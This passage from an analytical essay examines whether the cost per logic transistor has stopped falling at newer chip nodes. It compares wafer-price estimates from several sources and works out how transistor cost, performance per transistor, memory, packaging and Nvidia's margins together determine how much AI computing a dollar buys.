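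Two later sets of estimates cover the nodes after 28 nm. One is from *AI chips*, a 2020 report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces the report's table of prices. The other set is from *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM.

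| Node | Wafer price (CSET) | Price per chip (CSET) | Wafer price (*Defying Moore*, 12 nm = 1) | Transistor cost (*Defying Moore*, 12 nm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | $3,984 | $331 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 12 nm | as 16 nm | as 16 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 | – | – |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 | 1.69 | 0.62 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 | 2.11 | 0.52 |
| 3 nm | – | – | 2.62 | 0.50 |

Dividing CSET's wafer prices by its chip prices gives 12 chips per wafer at 16/12 nm and 71 at 5 nm. The chip therefore appears to have the same number of transistors at every node, so its price changes by the same percentage as the price per transistor. That price fell 30% from 16/12 nm to 7 nm and then rose 2% at 5 nm.

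The age of the equipment explains much of the levelling-off at 5 nm. CSET estimated prices for 2020 alone, when 5 nm factories were new and 7 nm equipment had already lost part of its book value. The investment needed per wafer rose 17% between the two nodes, but the estimated wafer price rose 82%. A buyer choosing a node in 2020 might have faced prices like these, but the estimates don't show how the nodes would compare with equipment of the same age.

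Scotten Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, argues that CSET's depreciation rate doesn't match TSMC's accounts and that its 5 nm wafer price is too high. If that price were 10% lower, the price per transistor would be 8% lower than at 7 nm instead of 2% higher. Jones has no connection to IBS's forecasts, but his company, IC Knowledge, sells cost models that compete with free estimates.

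*Defying Moore* estimates that the cost of a transistor fell 38% from 12 to 7 nm, 16% from 7 to 5 nm and 4% from 5 to 3 nm. The article argues for building AI chips at 12 nm, so its authors had no reason to exaggerate the savings at newer nodes. The size of the total fall is uncertain, because multiplying the article's wafer price by its area per transistor gives a 3 nm cost of 0.37 times the 12 nm cost, not 0.50. Still, both sets of estimates contradict the claim that the cost stayed flat from 28 nm onwards, unless it first rose a good deal between 28 and 16 nm.

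### What graphics cards can show

PC Gamer questioned Shah's claim by comparing two Nvidia graphics chips. The 28 nm GK104, from 2012, has 3.5 billion transistors, and the newer AD104, from TSMC's 5 nm family, has 35 billion. If the cost per transistor hadn't changed, the AD104 would cost ten times as much to make, but graphics card prices have risen far less than tenfold.

The card's price is a poor test of transistor cost, because the chip accounts for only a small part of the price. Each chip measures about 295 square millimetres, so roughly 200 fit on a wafer. At IBS's figure of $2,600 for a 28 nm wafer, the older chip cost about $13 before allowing for faulty ones. Even if a chip cost ten times as much, $130, the card could still sell for several hundred dollars.

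Wafer prices are more informative. At CSET's figure of $17,000 for a 5 nm wafer, the newer chip costs about $85, which is 6.5 times as much as the older one for ten times the transistors. Assuming equal yields, the cost per transistor would have fallen by about 35% in a decade, so PC Gamer's conclusion that transistors became cheaper is probably right. The old pattern of a 30% cut at each node would have lowered the cost by 83% over the five steps from 28 to 5 nm.

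PC Gamer makes the same argument about Intel's processors, which went from about 2 billion transistors to about 25 billion while their prices fell slightly. But Intel's profit margin is too large for those prices to show what a transistor costs to make.

### Wafer prices at 2 nm and beyond

The case for rising costs is stronger at the newest nodes. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at TSMC's N5 (5 nm) node and about $11 at A16, its 1.6 nm-class node, with costs roughly flat through N3E, a version of 3 nm, and rising after that. Bajarin considers anything from the high single digits to the low teens of dollars plausible for A16, and is more confident in the direction of the change than in the exact figures. Bajarin's firm, Creative Strategies, sells the full model to subscribers.

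The doubling depends heavily on the price of an A16 wafer. If a wafer costs $17,000 at N5 and $45,000 at A16, Bajarin's figures imply 30% more working transistors per wafer at A16. If the A16 wafer costs $30,000 instead, they imply 13% fewer, which is hard to believe for a denser process unless yields are very poor.

The $45,000 price is a rumour from the Taiwanese press, and outlets disagree about which node it refers to. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* applies it to A16, while TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) applies it to the later 1.4 nm process.

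Reports also differ on N2, the 2 nm node that precedes A16. TechNode gives $30,000 a wafer, compared with the $18,000 to $20,000 that HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives for 3 nm. PhoneArena's *Great news for phone buyers* reports an increase of only 10 to 20%, to between $22,000 and $24,000. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*, N2 fits about 15% more transistors into the same area than 3 nm. At equal yields, the possible prices lead to quite different results:

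| Price of an N2 wafer compared with 3 nm | Change in price per transistor |
|---|---|
| 10% higher | 4% lower |
| 20% higher | 4% higher |
| 50% higher ($20,000 to $30,000) | 30% higher |
| 67% higher ($18,000 to $30,000) | 45% higher |

So even the low reports imply that the price per transistor is about flat, and the high ones imply a steep rise. Better estimates probably exist, but they are commercial products. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026), for example, models costs and prices at 5, 3 and 2 nm using data on individual factories, and is available through the company's subscription platform.

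Yield adds uncertainty. TechSpot's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* describes a promising result for N2, but memory yields are a poor guide to yields for the largest AI chips. If defects occur at random and 90% of 100-square-millimetre chips are free of them, only about 43% of 800-square-millimetre chips will be. Designers recover some of the defective chips by switching off the faulty parts.

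A higher wafer price also needn't mean an equal rise in TSMC's costs. Bajarin estimates that the capacity to make 50,000 wafers a month costs about $16 billion at N5 and $28 billion to $30 billion at N2 and A16, partly because the new transistors make much of the older equipment unusable. Spread over five years of full production, the difference is $4,000 to $4,700 per wafer, about a third of the $13,000 gap between the price of an N5 wafer ($17,000) and an N2 wafer ($30,000). Materials and maintenance account for some of the rest, and profit probably does too. *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each*, an unsigned post on the blog Live in the Future, puts TSMC's gross margin at a record 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so production costs were about a third of sales.

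### Why the industry average can still fall

The average price of a transistor can fall even if logic transistors get no cheaper. Suppose an industry sells 997 memory transistors for a total of $30 and three logic transistors for a total of $70, so the average price is 10 cents. If memory output doubles and the price per memory transistor halves, total revenue stays at $100 and the average falls to 5 cents. The average would fall less if logic sales also grew. If buyers also bought twice as many logic transistors at the old price, revenue would rise to $170 and the average would fall only to 8.5 cents.

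Memory makers can also cut costs by stacking cells vertically, an option logic makers mostly lack. Flamm says Micron stopped planning flash memory nodes smaller than 16 nm and turned to stacking, which was cheaper and could use existing manufacturing technology. In 2015 Handel Jones projected that flash would cost less than 10 cents per gigabyte to make with 64 layers and 6 cents with 128.

Logic transistors can also become cheaper without a new node. TSMC writes off its equipment over five years, and Scotten Jones estimates that the cost of manufacturing a wafer drops by more than half after that. A 28 nm transistor therefore became much cheaper to make as the factories aged, though foundries keep part of the saving as profit.

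## What transistor cost implies for the price of AI computing

The computing power that a dollar buys depends on how many transistors it pays for and how much work each of them does:

operations per second per dollar = (transistors per dollar) × (operations per second per transistor)

Chip makers sell an AI processor as a module with its own memory. In this formula, transistors per dollar is the number of transistors on the module's logic chips divided by the price of the whole module, including memory, packaging and profit. It can therefore rise even if a transistor costs as much to manufacture as before. Nvidia's H100, the best-selling AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is an example. According to figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, a dollar spent on H100s bought 25% more computing in late 2025 than in early 2023, after adjusting for inflation. The chip was the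 same, but its price fell from about $30,000 to $26,000.

### What raises performance per transistor

A processor's peak speed is its number of arithmetic units times the operations each unit completes per clock cycle times the clock speed. According to Nvidia's *Inside Pascal* (2016), the version of the company's P100 chip for standard servers has 3,584 general-purpose cores and a top clock speed of 1.303 GHz. Each core can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in one cycle, which counts as two operations. The peak speed is therefore 3,584 × 2 × 1.303 billion, or 9.3 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Each core can also process 16-bit numbers in pairs, which doubles the speed to the 18.7 trillion that Nvidia (2016) advertised.

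A faster clock gets more work out of the same transistors but uses more power. Nvidia sold another version of the P100 that ran 14% faster and was rated at 300 watts instead of 250.

Matrix-multiplication units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, have a much larger effect. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying grids of numbers. An ordinary core needs a separate instruction for each multiply-and-add step, whereas a Tensor Core multiplies two small grids with a single instruction and uses each input several times. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids takes 64 steps but only 32 input numbers, while two 16 × 16 grids take 4,096 steps and 512 inputs. Designers can therefore devote more of the chip to arithmetic and less to handling instructions and moving data. Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores in the generation after the P100.

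Shorter numbers also make AI computing cheaper, because they take up less memory and the circuit for multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. AI chips have moved from 32-bit and 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones. A 4-bit number can have only 16 values, so Nvidia's 4-bit format adds a shared 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, which brings storage to 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia says the loss of accuracy compared with 8-bit numbers is often less than about 1%.

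Finally, designers can give up functions that AI doesn't need. Nvidia's Blackwell design (used in the B200 and GB200) and its later revision, Blackwell Ultra (used in the GB300), both have 208 billion transistors, but the revision is 50% faster at 4-bit arithmetic. In exchange, it is slower with 8-bit integers and with the 64-bit numbers that scientific simulations use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025).

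### How fast price-performance has risen

In 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis of 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them, which gives more weight to chips that sold more. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years.

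The growth was uneven. The averages below follow from Epoch's quarterly data, with the H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 (Q1) | 0.92 | 0% |
| Mid-2024 (Q2) | 0.98 | 0% |
| Late 2024 (Q4) | 1.29 | 20% |
| Mid-2025 (Q2) | 1.96 | 60% |
| Late 2025 (Q4) | 2.32 | 79% |

The average barely changed until mid-2024, then more than doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell. The period covers only one such switch, so the fitted growth rate of 49% a year is a shaky basis for a forecast. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because growth was slow at both ends of the period and fast in between.

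A change in which chips buyers could get also contributed to the rise in average performance per dollar. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for 11% of spending in early 2025 and had disappeared from the data by the end of the year. Excluding it would raise the early 2025 average by about 9%.

Epoch measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. A thousand operations on 4-bit numbers count the same as 250 on 16-bit numbers, so a chip doesn't score higher just for doing proportionally more operations on shorter numbers. The result still depends on which format gives the highest score. At 4 bits, the GB300 offers about 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200. But the two are equally fast at 8 bits and the GB300 is more expensive, so a buyer who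 needs 8-bit arithmetic gets about 12% less performance per dollar from it, though also 50% more memory.

The prices also differ in kind. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, Epoch uses what customers pay, which includes the designer's profit. For Google and Amazon, which mostly keep their chips for their own data centres, Epoch uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. This makes their chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer. Google's TPU v6e, for example, scores 5.88 on the scale in the table, compared with 2.33 for Nvidia's GB300.

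A 2022 Epoch AI study that is still widely quoted examined 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. It found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the chips that AI researchers used. The study gave every chip model equal weight and measured performance in 32-bit arithmetic, so the newer estimate of 1.7 years doesn't show that progress has accelerated.

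### From the P100 to the GB300

Epoch AI also compares two Nvidia chips nine years apart. The GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers about 200 times the performance. The 200 comes from 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, compared with 18.7 trillion at 16 bits:

(15,000 × 4) ÷ (18.7 × 16) ≈ 200

Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold. The GB300 has 208 billion transistors, 13.6 times as many as the P100's 15.3 billion, but its price is 5.5 times as high, so transistors per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. Performance rose 200-fold, so performance per transistor rose about 15-fold. Transistors per dollar grew by about 11% a year and performance per transistor by 35% a year.

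Adding the chips in between shows when the gains came. All figures in the table are multiples of the P100's.

| Chip | Transistors per dollar | Performance per transistor | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H100 (2022), at its 2025 price | 1.5 | 10 | 16 |
| GB200 (2024) | 2.8 | 10 | 28 |
| GB300 (2025) | 2.5 | 15 | 37 |

Performance per transistor rose tenfold in the first six years, mostly because of matrix units. It then stayed flat from the H100 to the GB200, and the last increase applies only to 4-bit calculations. Nearly all of the GB200's advantage over the H100 came from having more transistors per dollar.

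Cheaper manufacturing probably explains little of that advantage, because TSMC makes both the H100 and Blackwell on closely related processes. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, and Blackwell has 208 billion on more than 1,600 (Nvidia, 2024). Blackwell is at most a third denser, but it has twice as much silicon because it joins two chips in one package. On Epoch's figures, the price rose only about 40%. Nvidia could add that much silicon without raising the price much because silicon accounts for a small part of the price.

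The table below extends the nine-year rates for another ten years and then slows each factor in turn.

| Transistors per dollar | Performance per transistor | Doubling time of performance per dollar | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rising 11% a year | Keeps rising 35% a year | 1.7 years | 54-fold |
| Stop rising | Keeps rising 35% a year | 2.3 years | 20-fold |
| Keep rising 11% a year | Rises half as fast | 2.8 years | 12-fold |
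| Stop rising | Rises half as fast | 4.6 years | 4.5-fold |

If transistors per dollar stopped rising, growth in computing performance per dollar would slow to 35% a year, which is still fast. That rate is just below the bottom of Epoch's interval for 2023 to 2025, so the slowdown could take years to detect. Halving the growth rate of performance per transistor would slow progress more.

That pace will be hard to keep up. Adding matrix units to chips that had none was a one-time gain. Number formats have shrunk from 16 bits to 4 and can be halved at most twice more. The GB300 gained speed by giving up other kinds of arithmetic, which Nvidia can't do again. Power is also a constraint, since the GB300 draws up to 1,400 watts.

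Peak speed also overstates the gain for work that moves a lot of data. The P100 can read 732 gigabytes per second from its memory and the GB300 can read 8,000, which is 11 times as much but only twice as much per dollar. Because each number can now take up a quarter of the space, the GB300 can read about eight times as many numbers per dollar, still far short of the 37-fold gain in peak speed per dollar. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has improved even less. The GB300 has 5.7 times as many general-purpose cores as the P100 for 5.5 times the price, so it has gained little per dollar except through a faster clock. A series based on 32-bit performance, such as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), therefore misses most of the recent progress in AI chips.

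On the other hand, Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, looks like a large step forward. Nvidia says it has 336 billion transistors and can perform up to 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second when running AI models. If that speed is comparable with the GB300's 15,000 trillion, performance per transistor has doubled again. However, the "up to" figure may apply only under more favourable conditions.

### What the price of an AI chip pays for

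Logic silicon makes up only a small part of the GB300's price. Its 208 billion transistors cost about $1,100 at Bajarin's 5 nm estimate from the previous section, $5.40 per billion, and would cost about $2,300 at the much less certain A16 estimate of $11. Epoch's figures imply a selling price of about $42,000, so logic accounts for 3% of the price at the first estimate and 5% at the second.

Doubling the transistor cost would add about $1,200 to the cost of the module. If Nvidia passed on only that amount, the price would rise by 3%. But if it wanted to keep a gross margin of 75%, it would have to charge four dollars for every dollar of cost, so the price could rise by $4,700, or 11%.

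The breakdown in Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* also gives logic a small share.

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | about $1,000 | 16% |
| Logic | $900 | 14% |
| Everything else | about $500 | 8% |

High-bandwidth memory consists of DRAM chips stacked next to the processor, and packaging joins the stacks and the logic chips into one unit. The logic costs an estimated $4.30 per billion transistors, or about $5.50 including its share of the failed packages, which is close to Bajarin's figure. Epoch had to estimate most of the inputs. For instance, it assumed that a wafer costs $17,000 and that somewhere between 40 and 70% of the logic chips work.

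Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 across all AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Logic stayed at 13 or 14%, and packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

Packaging losses are the cost most likely to fall, because yields usually improve with practice. The estimated loss of $1,000 corresponds to a packaging yield of about 79%. At a 95% yield, the loss would be $200, and the $800 saved would be nearly the cost of the logic.

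Memory could become much cheaper once the current shortage ends, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. Chips also need more memory with each generation. The GB300 carries 288 gigabytes, which would cost about $4,300 at $15 per gigabyte. Raising the memory price by 50% would add nearly twice as much to the module's cost as doubling the transistor cost.

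Logic is less likely to become cheaper soon. According to Epoch AI, the four designers used about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, but over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. They could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers. That will be harder as Rubin and other AI chips move to 3 nm and need a larger share of the supply.

Nvidia's profit is much larger than any of these costs. At $30,000 to $40,000, a B200 sells for about five or six times what it costs to make. The company as a whole earns less on each dollar of sales, partly because it also sells complete servers. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending in October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. It expects 71 to 72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

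Gross margin also has to cover research and software, but Nvidia's operating expenses were only 8% of revenue, which left 67% as operating profit. If competition cut operating profit to 20% of revenue and costs stayed the same, prices would fall by about 59% and a dollar would buy 2.4 times as much computing.

Google's low costs show that such prices are possible. They don't show that its chips are better designed, because at its manufacturing cost a B200 would deliver 1.7 times as much performance per dollar as the TPU v6e. (This comparison slightly favours the B200, since Google's cost includes its partners' profit.)

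### Whether AI hardware progress will slow

The case for a slowdown holds even if logic is inexpensive today, because adding silicon is cheap only while silicon is a small part of a chip's cost. If the next nine years repeated the last nine, a top AI chip would have 2.8 trillion transistors and sell for about $230,000. At $11 per billion transistors, its logic would cost $31,000, which is more than half of what a seller with a 75% gross margin could spend on manufacturing.

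The two factors are also linked. Smaller transistors use less energy each time they switch, which lets designers run more of them at once without overheating the chip. If new nodes became so expensive that chip makers adopted them more slowly, performance per transistor would probably improve more slowly too.

The opposing argument is that other improvements can sustain progress for years. Rubin suggests that designers still have new ideas, packaging yields can improve, and Nvidia's profit leaves a lot of room for price cuts. But the 2.4-fold gain from much lower profits would come only once, and it equals about two years of progress at 49% a year. Nvidia's margin has barely moved so far.

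Higher volume would lower chip prices less than the experience curve might suggest. It would spread the fixed cost of design over more chips, but Nvidia's operating expenses, which include design costs, are so small a share of revenue that removing them would lower prices by only 8%. In the short run, more orders also raise the price of scarce memory.

Over the next few years, chip design, memory prices and Nvidia's pricing are likely to affect how much computing a dollar buys more than the cost of a logic transistor does. If chips keep growing at their present rate, transistor cost becomes a serious constraint over a decade. These estimates exclude networking, cooling, power supply and buildings, which Epoch AI leaves out of its component costs. Cheaper transistors would do little to reduce those expenses.

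The price of a given level of AI ability falls much faster than the price of hardware, because software improves too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, they attribute about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms. If algorithms kept that pace, a slowdown in hardware improvement from 49% to 35% a year would reduce the combined improvement only from about 4.5-fold to 4-fold a year.
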